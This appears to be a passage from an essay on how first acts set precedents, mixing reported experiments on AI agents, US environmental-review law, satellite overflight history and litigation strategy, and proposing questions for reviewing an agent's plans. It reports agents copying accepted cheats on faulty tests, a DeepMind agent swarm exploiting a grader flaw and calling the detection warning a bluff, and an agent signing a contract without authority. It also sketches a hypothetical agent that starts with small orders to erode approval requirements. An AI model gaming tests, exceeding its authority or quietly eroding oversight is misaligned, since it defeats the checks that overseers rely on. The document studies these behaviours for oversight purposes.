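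In a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people inferred too much from an AI system's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A supplier who watches an agent negotiate a complicated contract may assume that it can also do easy tasks, such as counting brackets.

These results may be out of date. In the first of Manoli and colleagues' studies, only 27% of participants reported using AI or robotic devices at work, and people who now use several systems every day may be better at telling them apart. Generalising from one system to another may also have become more reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies get their systems from many different suppliers, so an error in one is weak evidence about another. But two companies' AI purchasing agents may now run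 on the same underlying model, and a supplier who sees one of them exceed its authority has some reason to worry about the other.

### Agents that copy their teammates

AI agents can also learn from a first act. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

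When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. The team instructions also contributed to this difference, because they said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

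A later experiment is more informative, because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, the first example mattered much more than the next two combined. This pattern did not hold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

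Vaid also tested whether agents still copy a cheat after its acceptance has been reversed. In one group, agents saw an accepted cheat, and 96% copied it. Another group saw the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and 68% still copied it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. This fits the audit result, but the reviewer's result is more encouraging, since about two-thirds of the agents followed the rule.

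Agents may copy an accepted cheat for two reasons. They may take its acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them a method that works, which they still know after the system withdraws its approval. An observer can learn both lessons from a cancelled contract too.

Whether the habit carries over to new work seems to depend on what the agent remembers:

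- When the second problem came in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty.
- When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.
- In larger networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

An operator can therefore remove much of the habit by starting a new conversation, which wouldn't work with a supplier's sales staff. But if the cheat is still in the shared record, the next agent to open that record may learn the same thing.

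Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of the larger networks, which had 256 agents each. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this may not have been copying, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

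### When another company gets fined

Vaid's agents saw their teammates' work, but an agent may instead only hear what happened to somebody else, as the furniture company's competitors heard about the bracket contract. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. Each had to recommend a printer toner supplier under an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others.

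News that another company had been fined made some models far more likely to recommend compliance. In one set of trials with weak enforcement, the share of compliant recommendations rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit made models less likely to recommend compliance, but this effect was smaller and statistically significant for only two of the twelve models.

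Okamoto and colleagues also found a result similar to the day-care one. When the instructions only required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative, so an agent that broke the rule would save the amount of the fine and would probably not have to pay it. As in Haifa, the small penalty replaced an unknown consequence with a known and affordable one. Several other models barely reacted to the added information when the rule was a direct command.

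Each condition had at most 25 trials, so the individual percentages are rough. Okamoto and colleagues also put the news directly into the instructions and did not test whether its effect would last after it was removed.

### Agents that objected

The first cheater in Vaid's networks was planted, but one emerged by itself in a Google DeepMind study of how AI agents collaborate, as The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reported in September 2026. The team gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them that it would detect any cheating. The agents had a message board and a shared library, and the system automatically added every proof it accepted to the library.

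The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one found a flaw in the grader, its method spread through the library, and within half an hour the swarm had "solved" the other 34. According to The Next Web, the agents reacted in four ways:

- 9% cheated and dismissed the rule.
- 5% refused at first and cheated later.
- 24% objected.
- 62% never noticed.

Most of the DeepMind agents did not know that anyone was cheating, which helps explain why the 14% in the headline is so far below Vaid's 94%. Of the 38 that noticed, 14 (37%) cheated. The setting also rewarded cheating, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted answer, so honest agents lost their chance while they worked. One agent that changed its mind wrote that the warning about detection "now appears to be a bluff", since it had seen others cheat without consequences.

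Some of the other 24 policed the library without being asked. One audited it and told three others that the proofs were worthless. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or asked for the cheaters to lose their credit. The library was open to everyone, which made these responses possible but had also let the cheating spread. They sent their formal complaints to an address that no one was reading during the run.

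Vaid's experiments suggest why the DeepMind agents' objections had so little effect. In small teams where the cheat wasn't labeled as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed that it had. By the time the DeepMind agents objected, the system had already accepted the cheats and put them in the library.

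### Taking an act back

Only the Haifa study and Vaid's audit experiment directly tested a withdrawal. In Haifa, lateness didn't fall at all after the managers cancelled the fine. In Vaid's experiments, a line about an audit reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The same model had cheated 44% of the time when it could see no accepted cheat, so the line removed roughly half of the increase that came with seeing one, if figures from separate experiments can be compared this way.

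The observers also received different information about the two withdrawals. The notice in Haifa gave no reason for cancelling the fine, and when asked, managers said the fine had been a trial. According to the line in Vaid's record, the acceptance had been wrong and there had been a penalty. An explained reversal may therefore work better than a silent one, but this is only a guess because parents and language models are so different.

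If that guess is right, telling the supplier that the furniture company's agent had no authority to sign would change the supplier's expectations more than just cancelling the order. Vaid's results on warnings suggest that the message would work even better on Monday, before the supplier accepted the order. It would not affect the competitor with the $50,000 limit, who heard the story secondhand and may never hear the correction.

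## Reviews that had to consider precedent: US environmental law and the first satellites

From 1978 to 2020, US federal regulations directed agencies to consider, before approving a project, whether it might set a precedent. American officials had asked a similar question in 1955, when they planned a satellite that would fly over other countries without permission. Without the comparison groups that experimenters use, both the agencies and the satellite planners had to guess how other people would interpret something that had not happened yet. Some of their written guesses survive.

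### One consideration out of ten

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to do. Once an agency has properly studied a dam's effects and explained its decision, for example, NEPA does not stop it from building the dam, even if the dam will do harm.

The review usually runs in stages:

1. The agency checks whether the plan belongs to a category of actions that it has already found harmless. If so, it does no further study.
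2. If not, it writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short document that asks whether the effects may be significant.
3. If they may be, it has to prepare an environmental impact statement, a full study that compares alternatives and usually gives the public longer to comment.
4. If they are not, it publishes a finding of no significant impact. The Ninth Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states, expects "a convincing statement of reasons" with that finding.

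Much therefore depends on the word "significantly", which the statute left undefined. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, defined it in its *National Environmental Policy Act* (1978) regulations. It told agencies to look at an action's context and intensity, and listed ten considerations under intensity. The sixth, in the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), was how far the action "may establish a precedent for future actions with significant effects". The same item also covered an action that settled, in principle, a question the agency would face later.

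The first half covers cases such as an agency that lets one company drill in a valley and may then find it hard to refuse the next, even if it has promised nothing. The second half covers decisions in principle, such as an announcement that valleys are open to drilling, even if the first well is tiny. Only the first half required the later actions to have significant effects, so a precedent for planting trees would not normally have mattered under it. A precedent could not block a project under NEPA. At most, it could count toward requiring a full study instead of a short assessment.

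### The Makah whale hunt

The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, secured the right to hunt whales in an 1855 treaty but stopped whaling in the 1920s. After the government took the local gray whales off the endangered species list in 1994, the tribe decided to start again.

The US government wanted approval first from the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which restricts whaling but makes an exception for aboriginal peoples who hunt for subsistence. In 1997, the United States and Russia jointly requested a quota of 620 gray whales over five years, 20 of them for the Makah. Some delegates doubted that a tribe that had not hunted whales for 70 years could qualify. The IWC avoided settling the disagreement by approving a quota for groups whose needs "have been recognised", without saying who had to recognise them.

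Makah hunters killed one whale on 17 May 1999. The following year, the Ninth Circuit threw out the government's environmental assessment and required a new one, because officials had agreed to support the hunt before finishing the first.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Draft Environmental Assessment on Issuing a Quota to the Makah Indian Tribe* (2001) addresses precedent in one paragraph. The service thought the hunt was unlikely to lead to whaling by other tribes in the United States or Canada. No other American tribe had a treaty that mentioned whaling, and none had told the service it was interested. Canada was outside the International Whaling Commission, and the United States opposed whaling by Canadian tribes without the commission's approval. On the next page, the service conceded that approval would "send the signal that it is possible to carry on traditional whaling". It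 expected Native American groups to welcome the signal and opponents of the hunt to dislike it, but did not consider what anyone might do in response.

The final assessment found no significant impact, and opponents of the hunt sued. In *Anderson v. Evans* (2002, amended 2004), the Ninth Circuit ordered a full study. Its main reason was that only a small number of whales return to the waters off Washington each summer, and nobody knew whether others would replace those the hunters killed.

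Precedent was the second reason. Judge Marsha Berzon began by discounting it. A quota for one group does not bind anyone who decides on a later quota, even for the same group, so the factor was "insufficient on its own" to show a significant effect. But she found enough in the opponents' argument to support the case for a full study, and described how the harm could come about:

- Before 1997, IWC members had understood that only the IWC could decide which groups qualified for the exception.
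- The new wording left that open, and the United States had then recognised the Makah's needs itself.
- Another government could cite this when it declared that its own whaling communities qualified.
- If enough governments did so, more whales would die.

The opinion also noted signs that governments were already linking one group's quota to another's. In 2002, Japan had tried to block quotas for Alaskan and Siberian peoples until its own whaling communities got one. But the assessment had considered only tribes in the United States and Canada. Berzon called its failure to consider later IWC negotiations "a troubling vacuum".

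The agencies had asked whether the hunt would set a precedent, and their reasoning about other tribes was reasonable, though the court did not fully accept that either. Their larger mistake was misjudging who else might treat the hunt as a precedent, and a person reviewing an AI agent's plan could easily do the same. An American tribe without a whaling treaty would see an obvious difference between itself and the Makah, but a foreign government that wanted more whaling would care much less about the treaty than about who gets to decide whether a hunt is allowed.

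### A permit that expired

By the time the court issued its opinion, the quota had run out. The government argued that there was nothing left to decide and asked for a rehearing. In June 2004, the judges refused to withdraw the opinion and gave five reasons, one of them about precedent. "Precedential harms continue to flow from the government's action," they wrote, and withdrawing the opinion would leave those harms without a remedy.

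This is an unusually direct statement that a precedent can outlast the act that set it. The permit no longer allowed anyone to kill a whale, but a foreign government could still point out that the United States had issued it. The judges probably did not need this reason to let the case continue, because the government had also told them that it expected to issue a similar quota the next year, with a similar assessment.

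The delay was hard on the tribe. The same decision held that the hunt needed a waiver or permit under a separate law that protects marine mammals, and the government did not grant the waiver until June 2024. The precedent factor did not cause most of that wait, but anyone who wants to add questions to a review should consider how a longer review would affect the people waiting for a decision.

### Gelded horses in Nevada

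Sixteen years after the amended whale decision, the same court rejected a precedent argument. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages wild horses on public land, had too many in northeastern Nevada. Among other measures, it planned to geld (castrate) some of the males it would otherwise have permanently removed, and to return them to the range. Campaigners wanted a full study, partly because they thought the plan would set a precedent.

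In *American Wild Horse Campaign v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit found that the Bureau of Land Management's gelding plan set no precedent, because the plan did not make gelding an accepted way of managing the horse population and the bureau had released gelded horses before.

| | Makah whale hunt | Gelded horses |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval might settle | Whether a government can recognise its own whaling communities | Whether gelding is an accepted way to control wild horses |
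| Had the agency left that open? | No, it had acted as though it could recognise the Makah's needs | Yes, the plan did not make gelding an accepted tool |
| Who might rely on it later | Other members of the IWC | Mainly the bureau itself |
| Role of precedent in the ruling | Supported the order for a full study | None |

Neither ruling states a general test, but together they suggest a fairly clear one. A court looks for an undecided question that the approval would help settle, and for someone who could use the approval to settle it. The approval doesn't have to bind that person, but if it doesn't, the challenger needs a believable account of how that person would use it, and probably some other evidence of environmental harm. A challenger who can say only that others might follow is speculating and will probably lose.

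Under this test, an agency does better if it describes its action narrowly. The bureau benefited from not having declared gelding a standard tool, much as the furniture company's manager could limit what a supplier concludes from one accepted order by writing that it is an exception. This is sensible as long as the narrow description is honest. An agency that released gelded horses every year under a series of one-off plans would in practice be using gelding as a standard tool.

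The point about earlier releases is weaker. Observers do learn less from a second release than from the first. But if nobody examined the first as a precedent, perhaps because it was small, the agency can later cite it as a reason not to examine the second. A practice could become normal this way without any reviewer considering whether it should.

### Why the factor disappeared

In 2020, the Council on Environmental Quality dropped seven of the ten considerations, including the one about precedent. Its *Final Rule Response to Comments* (2020) records the arguments on both sides.

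Supporters of the change complained that agencies and courts sometimes treated the list as "a rote checklist" that required a separate written justification for every item, even irrelevant ones. Others said that short assessments could take years because officials were trying to avoid legal challenges. The council agreed that its considerations should not be a rote checklist. It described the language it had cut as "extraneous and beyond the scope of the statute" and said it had kept the substance.

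Opponents said that agencies might now ignore precedent, among other things. The council responded by discussing projects carried out in parts. An agency still had to study closely related actions together, so it could not split a highway into short stretches and call each one insignificant. For other future actions, it had to consider effects that were "reasonably foreseeable" and had "a reasonably close causal relationship" to the decision in front of it.

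This covers the highway but not imitation by strangers, such as foreign whalers, whose hunting was not a later stage of the Makah hunt. Their hunting may have been foreseeable, given what Japan was already doing, but a close causal relationship would be harder to show because another government had to choose to allow it. Precedents usually work this way, with someone else making a free choice and giving the first act as a reason, so a rule that counts only close causes will tend to miss them.

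The council removed a different item on the list, which asked whether an action's effects were likely to be "highly controversial", arguing that controversy is hard to assess objectively and does not show that an effect is significant. It did not say the same about precedent, but could have, since two honest officials can easily disagree about whether anybody will copy a decision. A vague question in a compulsory review also gives opponents something to sue over.

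The whale case gives some support to each side. The factor did not lead the agencies to consider the right observers, and they wrote a confident paragraph about the wrong ones. But it did require them to put their reasoning in writing, where a judge could see what they had missed. Without the factor, the opponents would have had to persuade the court that precedent mattered at all before they could argue about this particular precedent.

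The next administration rewrote the rules again. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *CEQ Finalizes the Second Phase of its Revisions to NEPA Regulations* describes the 2024 version as part of an effort to restore the rigour that the rules had before 2020. That version brought back the terms "context" and "intensity", but the list of intensity factors in the Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions Phase 2* (2024) did not include precedent. Officials restored other factors, such as endangered species and highly uncertain effects, so hostility to environmental review cannot explain the omission. They may have thought that the requirement to study foreseeable effects was enough.

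The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule on 8 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the council acted because it concluded that it lacked the power to issue such rules, and it did not reconsider the merits of earlier versions. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that asking about precedent was a bad idea.

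NEPA itself is still in force, and agencies now rely on their own procedures. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy can amend its procedures at any time, even for a single case. Courts still review agencies' reasons. In *Friends of Animals v. Burgum* (2026), decided six days after the final rule, the Ninth Circuit upheld the approval of a corral for up to 4,000 wild horses and burros after finding that the Bureau of Land Management had convincingly explained why the effects were insignificant. An agency can still discuss precedent in such an explanation, but the national regulation that required it to do so is no longer in force.

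### A satellite as a test case

The officials who planned the first American satellite had no checklist. They thought about precedent because they wanted to set one.

In 1955, international law gave every country control of the airspace above its territory, so a foreign aircraft needed permission to enter. Nobody had settled how high that control went. A satellite cannot steer around countries, and the first one would pass over dozens of them. Every flight would need permission from all of those governments if satellites were treated like aircraft, but from none of them if satellites were treated like ships on the high seas.

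The answer mattered to the United States because it wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space. The US military had been interested in spacecraft for at least ten years. Hall recounts in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* that the commander of the Army Air Forces told the Secretary of War in 1945 that the country would soon be able to build "space ships capable of operating outside the atmosphere".

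The National Security Council's *NSC 5520*, a secret policy paper of May 1955, relayed a scientific panel's recommendations to begin an immediate programme to launch a very small satellite and to re-examine international law on "Freedom of Space". The paper treated a small scientific satellite as a test of that principle, and said the programme should avoid anything that implied a need for prior consent from the countries it passed over.

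That last instruction shows how carefully the planners had thought about precedent. Asking for permission would have suggested that satellites need it, even if asking was polite and many governments would probably have agreed. The Soviet Union could then have refused permission for a satellite with a camera.

The council approved the project on 26 May, and the White House announced it two months later. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) presented the project as an American contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific research programme that would begin in 1957. This was true but incomplete. The American committee for the geophysical year had already approved a budget of more than $9.7 million that included ten rocket systems (USNC, 1955). Historians still disagree about how much the hope of flying over the Soviet Union influenced the decision.

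Wanting to appear peaceful may have kept the Americans from launching the first satellite. Officials chose a new Navy rocket, Vanguard, over an Army proposal based on a missile. They also had technical reasons, but the Army's rocket would probably have been ready sooner.

### Sputnik and the missing protests

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. It carried a radio transmitter whose signal amateurs all over the world could hear, so no government could claim not to know about it. The Soviets had not asked other countries for permission to fly over them.

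Six days later, Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, reminded the National Security Council that one aim of the American programme had been to establish the freedom of outer space. He said the Soviets had been very helpful with this, because their satellite had passed over practically every country on earth and so far nobody had protested.

Sputnik burned up on 4 January 1958. At the end of that month, the United States launched its own first satellite, Explorer 1, which also crossed other countries without permission. The Soviet Union could hardly object. Although Sputnik was gone, the way governments had reacted to it was already part of the argument about the next satellite.

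Customary international law consists of rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or allows it. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, stated that silence can be evidence of that belief, but only if the silent states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Sputnik easily meets the first condition, since any foreign ministry could have sent a note of protest. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Both superpowers had announced satellites in advance as part of an international research programme involving dozens of countries. A government that said nothing in October 1957 may have accepted that satellites are free to pass overhead. Or it may have accepted only that scientists could launch a few of them during the geophysical year, or had no opinion about how high its airspace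 went.

American officials treated the matter as still open. Within a year, they had written the National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958). Its successor, the Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), had separate sections on reconnaissance satellites and international principles. They had reason to be careful, because nobody had said what they were agreeing to, and a silent precedent is especially easy to describe in different ways.

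The Soviet Union soon took advantage of this. After American satellites began to photograph its territory in 1960, it argued that the freedom to explore space did not include spying from there. In 1962, it asked the United Nations to declare such spying incompatible with the peaceful conquest of space. By 1963 it had its own spy satellites, and it dropped the demand. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then made space free for all states to explore and use, without mentioning reconnaissance.

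In a 1969 dissenting opinion about the seabed, Manfred Lachs, a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote that the states that launched the first satellites had not asked for permission and other states had not protested. In this way, he said, freedom of movement in space had become law within a remarkably short time.

The planners of 1955 had therefore predicted the norm correctly. They had also considered that the Soviet Union might launch first, but they worried about the blow to American prestige and did not foresee that a Soviet launch would do more for the freedom of space than an American one. The Soviet Union was the country most likely to protest against foreign satellites, and it had just sent its own over other countries.

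## How a reviewer could assess the precedent in an agent's plan

Before an AI agent acts, a person reviewing its plan can ask who might object to the action and who might copy it. The officials who planned the first American satellite thought carefully about which governments might object to it, while those who approved the Makah whale hunt overlooked the governments most likely to copy it. This precedent review is a proposal based on the cases and experiments above. Nobody has tested it, and a trial might show that it needs different questions.

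### Six questions

The answers below are for the bracket contract, as a reviewer might have written them on Monday morning.

1. Under which descriptions is this act a first? It is one more automated order, but also the first contract that the company's agent has signed alone.
2. Who will notice? The supplier's sales staff will, then the company's own lawyers, and then anyone they talk to.
3. Which later acts would these people treat as the same? Probably other orders of about this size, but not a factory lease.
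4. Who would rely on it? The supplier might stop asking who approved an order.
5. What response would confirm or cancel it? Paying without comment would confirm it. An email calling the order an exception would limit it.
6. What would declining to act signal? If the reviewer stops the order before it goes out, the supplier learns nothing. If she stops it halfway through a negotiation, the supplier learns that the agent's promises need checking.

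When answering the first question, the reviewer can ignore a description of the act unless she can name somebody who would use it to make a decision. Without this limit, every act would count, because every act is a first under some description. The order may also be the first that an agent has placed for brackets during a thunderstorm. The reviewer can ignore the thunderstorm, but she keeps "signed without approval" because the supplier will have to decide whether to ask for approval next time. American judges did something similar with environmental decisions when they looked for an open question and a party who could use the approval to settle it.

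This test also limits the reviewer's work, since the review would end at the first question for most routine emails and price checks. The test will miss some cases, because a lawyer five years from now may find a use for a description that nobody foresaw during the review.

The reviewer should put the questions to the whole plan as well as to each step. The classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose, for example, apply to one call at a time. Suppose the agent plans to do five things:

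- ask three suppliers for quotes
- accept one supplier's standard terms on its website
- reserve a production slot that costs $50 to release
- pay a deposit from a budget that the manager has already approved
- confirm the quantity and the delivery date

The agent has taken each of these steps before, for different purchases. But together they commit the company to $60,000 of brackets without anyone approving the purchase, which has never happened before. To catch this, the reviewer can write one sentence about what the plan achieves and ask the six questions about that sentence. An agent could still spread the same steps over several plans and weeks, so she also needs a record of what it has recently done with the same supplier.

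Caution can also block good precedents. Suppose an agent realises that it has entered another company's server by mistake, and plans to tell that company immediately. This might be the first time an AI agent has reported its own break-in, and it would set a good example. A reviewer who delayed every unprecedented action for a week would discourage prompt reporting. She should therefore record whether later acts that follow the precedent would be welcome, as well as how many there might be.

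### A rough estimate

The reviewer can combine some of her answers into a number:

```
extra acts a year = chance that others notice
                  × chance that they treat later acts as the same kind
                  × later acts a year
                  × change in the chance that each goes ahead without sign-off
```

All the inputs here are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that other firms hear about the bracket order, and a 50% chance that those who hear treat their own agents' orders as the same kind of case. Those agents place 2,000 comparable orders a year, and the example adds two percentage points to the chance that each one goes ahead without sign-off. The estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 × 2,000 × 0.02, or 6 extra unapproved orders a year.

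This is a very weak prediction. The answer would fall to about 0.4 if every input were half as large and rise to 96 if every input were twice as large. The experiments on AI agents suggest that the last input could be much too low when the observers are other agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised one model's cheating rate by about 50 percentage points. Using 50 points instead of two would raise the estimate for the brackets to 150.

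The estimate is more useful for comparing plans, because some errors affect every plan equally. The table compares three ways to buy the same brackets.

| Plan | Chance of notice | Chance of "same kind" | Extra acts a year, 2,000 later orders | Extra acts a year, 500 later orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts the order and the manager signs | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| The agent signs and nobody announces it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
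| The agent signs and the company issues a press release | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.8 | 7.2 |

A reviewer who has no idea whether there will be 500 later orders or 2,000 still gets the same ranking, because the press release comes out 4.8 times worse than signing quietly in both columns. Mistakes about a single plan could more easily change the ranking. Signing quietly becomes the worse plan if twice as many people notice the order as she expects, all of them treat it as the same kind of act, and she has also overestimated the press release's publicity by half.

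The formula leaves out several things. The change in the last line can be negative, as with the competitor that heard about the brackets and put off buying an agent. If some firms loosen their rules and others tighten them, the total could be zero even though the act changed a great deal, so the reviewer should estimate the two groups separately. Extra acts can also prompt more acts. If each prompts half an act on average, the 6 become 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, for a total of 12. If each prompts 0.9, the total is 60. The formula also counts all acts equally, though six unapproved orders for $400 of screws matter much less than six for $60,000 of brackets.

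An estimate made by multiplying four guesses is itself a guess. People's record of forecasting norms is not encouraging, and even the satellite planners, who predicted theirs correctly, did not expect the Soviet Union to establish it for them. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give up a valuable plan because of the estimate, but it matters less when a precaution takes little effort. For example, an email calling an order an exception is worth sending even if the true figure is a tenth of the estimate. The company could also write down its estimates and check after three months how many suppliers had stopped asking for approval, which would at least show whether its reviewers were getting better at estimating.

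### People who choose their first cases

Some lawyers already plan precedents as part of their job. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, such as a person injured in a car accident, and repeat players, such as the insurance company that pays the claim. The injured person wants as much money as possible from this case. The insurer will face the same question hundreds of times, so it can "play for rules" by settling cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fighting those likely to produce a favorable one.

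Fighting a case can make sense for a repeat player even when it costs more than the case is worth. Galanter quotes a study of American car makers sued by their dealers under a new law. The manufacturers wanted guidelines for the future, so they could afford to spend $40,000 in lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. The US government was selective about which losses to appeal. It took only about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs.

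By this logic, Air Canada should have paid Jake Moffatt, because an airline with a chatbot will face the same question again, and his was a terrible case to fight. According to Galanter, companies make such mistakes partly because they act through employees with worries of their own, though nothing on the public record shows that this happened at Air Canada.

Researchers disagree about how much the strategy achieves. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reports that a large body of research confirms that repeat players do relatively well. But *A Classic at 25* argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. Repeat players also tend to be rich, and may win because they hire better lawyers.

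Poorer groups have planned precedents too. In the 1930s, lawyers for the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, began challenging racial segregation in education under the leadership of Charles Hamilton Houston. The law then allowed separate schools if they were equal. The lawyers started with law schools and other graduate schools. Many southern states had no law school for Black students, so they could hardly claim to offer an equal one, and the cases affected few white families. In 1938, the Supreme Court held that Missouri could not meet its duty to a Black applicant, Lloyd Gaines, by paying for him to study in another state. In 1950, it found that a separate law school for Black students in Texas was unequal, partly because it lacked the older school's reputation. By the time the Court ruled against segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the lawyers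 could cite a series of rulings that each went slightly further than the last.

Campaigners also chose whose case to build on. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat. Local leaders decided not to organise a campaign around her, partly because of her age. Nine months later, they organised one around Rosa Parks. Colvin became a plaintiff in the federal lawsuit that ended bus segregation in the city, but most people remember Parks as the first.

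The lawyers did nothing improper, since they argued in open court and the states could answer them. But a famous first case is often one that somebody selected from several candidates, so a reviewer should find out who selected it and what the other candidates were.

### When the agent chooses

AI agents may eventually make such choices themselves. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that advanced agents will be subject to law in practice, use contracts and courts to get things done, and help write and enforce the rules. An agent with all three roles would have an incentive to shape rules in its own favour. For example, it might draft lenient cryptocurrency regulations because strict ones would hinder its own transactions. Kolt acknowledges that agents cannot sue in their own names, but notes that they could recruit humans through websites that already exist for this purpose.

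Kolt does not discuss whether agents would pick favourable first cases; that is an inference from combining his argument with Galanter's. A purchasing agent has little at stake in any single order and expects thousands more, which is close to Galanter's description of a repeat player. Even an agent with no desire for power, whose only goal is to reduce purchasing delays over the coming year, would benefit if suppliers stopped asking for approval.

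Such an agent would start with $400 of screws rather than $60,000 of brackets. It would buy them from an easygoing supplier that accepts returns, in a week when the manager is busy. Nobody would object, and the next order could be slightly larger. The screws would also do better on a reversibility check, because the company can send them back. So the plan that looks safest when each order is judged separately is also the best way to establish the habit. Starting small does not show that an agent is scheming, though, since a careful human buyer would do the same.

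A sufficiently capable planner could foresee effects that no human reviewer would think of, and the six questions would not reveal them. The company can still take some choices away from the agent without understanding its reasons:

- A person can decide which order goes first, or draw one at random from several that would be acceptable. The agent may still influence the outcome through the list it offers.
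- Permission to sign can expire after 20 orders unless the manager renews it, so that small orders do not quietly become a standing rule.
- A second AI system can review the plan and look for precedents that people would miss. Kolt discusses this kind of oversight and warns that it is neither trivial nor free of risk. He also notes that many agents depend on a handful of underlying models, so the reviewing system might share the planner's blind spots.

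All of these have drawbacks. An order chosen at random may be a worse purchase, and a manager who has to renew a permission every month may start renewing it without reading it.

### Ways to limit a precedent

If the act goes ahead anyway, the company can try to reduce its effect on later acts. The simplest way is to repudiate it promptly by telling the supplier that the agent had no authority and giving the reason. Vaid's audit experiment suggests that this only partly works. The message also has to reach everyone who heard about the act.

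A no-precedent clause is a statement, made at the time of an act, that the act should not count in future. The best-known American example is in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), in which the Supreme Court stopped the recount of Florida's presidential vote because the state had no uniform standard for judging ballots. The Court added that its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances". A federal appeals court still relied on the case in 2011, in a dispute over which provisional ballots an Ohio county had to count. The phrase may have had some effect, since the Supreme Court itself has hardly cited the decision. But the appeals court was considering an election in which officials had treated similar ballots differently, and *Bush v. Gore* was the obvious case to cite.

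Federal appeals courts similarly mark most of their opinions as non-precedential, so later judges don't have to follow them. Lawyers may still cite any such opinion issued since 2007, and they do when it helps their case.

A clause works better between two companies, as with the email calling the bracket order an exception, but it doesn't bind anyone else. Galanter assumes that out-of-court settlements set no precedent, but adds that they gain a kind of precedent value when lawyers share information about them, as happened with car accidents. The same could happen if suppliers share information about AI agents.

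A company that has lost in court may try to get the judgment vacated, meaning cancelled. The leading American case is *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). The two sides had settled a bankruptcy dispute while it was before the Supreme Court, and the creditor asked the Court to vacate a lower court's ruling against it. The justices unanimously refused, reasoning that precedents are valuable to the legal community as a whole and are not merely the property of the parties. Courts usually vacate a judgment when events outside the parties' control make an appeal pointless, but they do so after a settlement only in exceptional circumstances.

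Without this rule, a party that is often in court could pay its opponents to help it erase unfavorable rulings and keep the favorable ones. An AI developer that had lost a ruling on its agents' authority would have an obvious reason to try. Even when a court vacates a judgment, the opinion remains in the law libraries. It no longer binds anyone, but a later judge who finds the reasoning convincing can adopt it.

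### Utah's prescribing pilots

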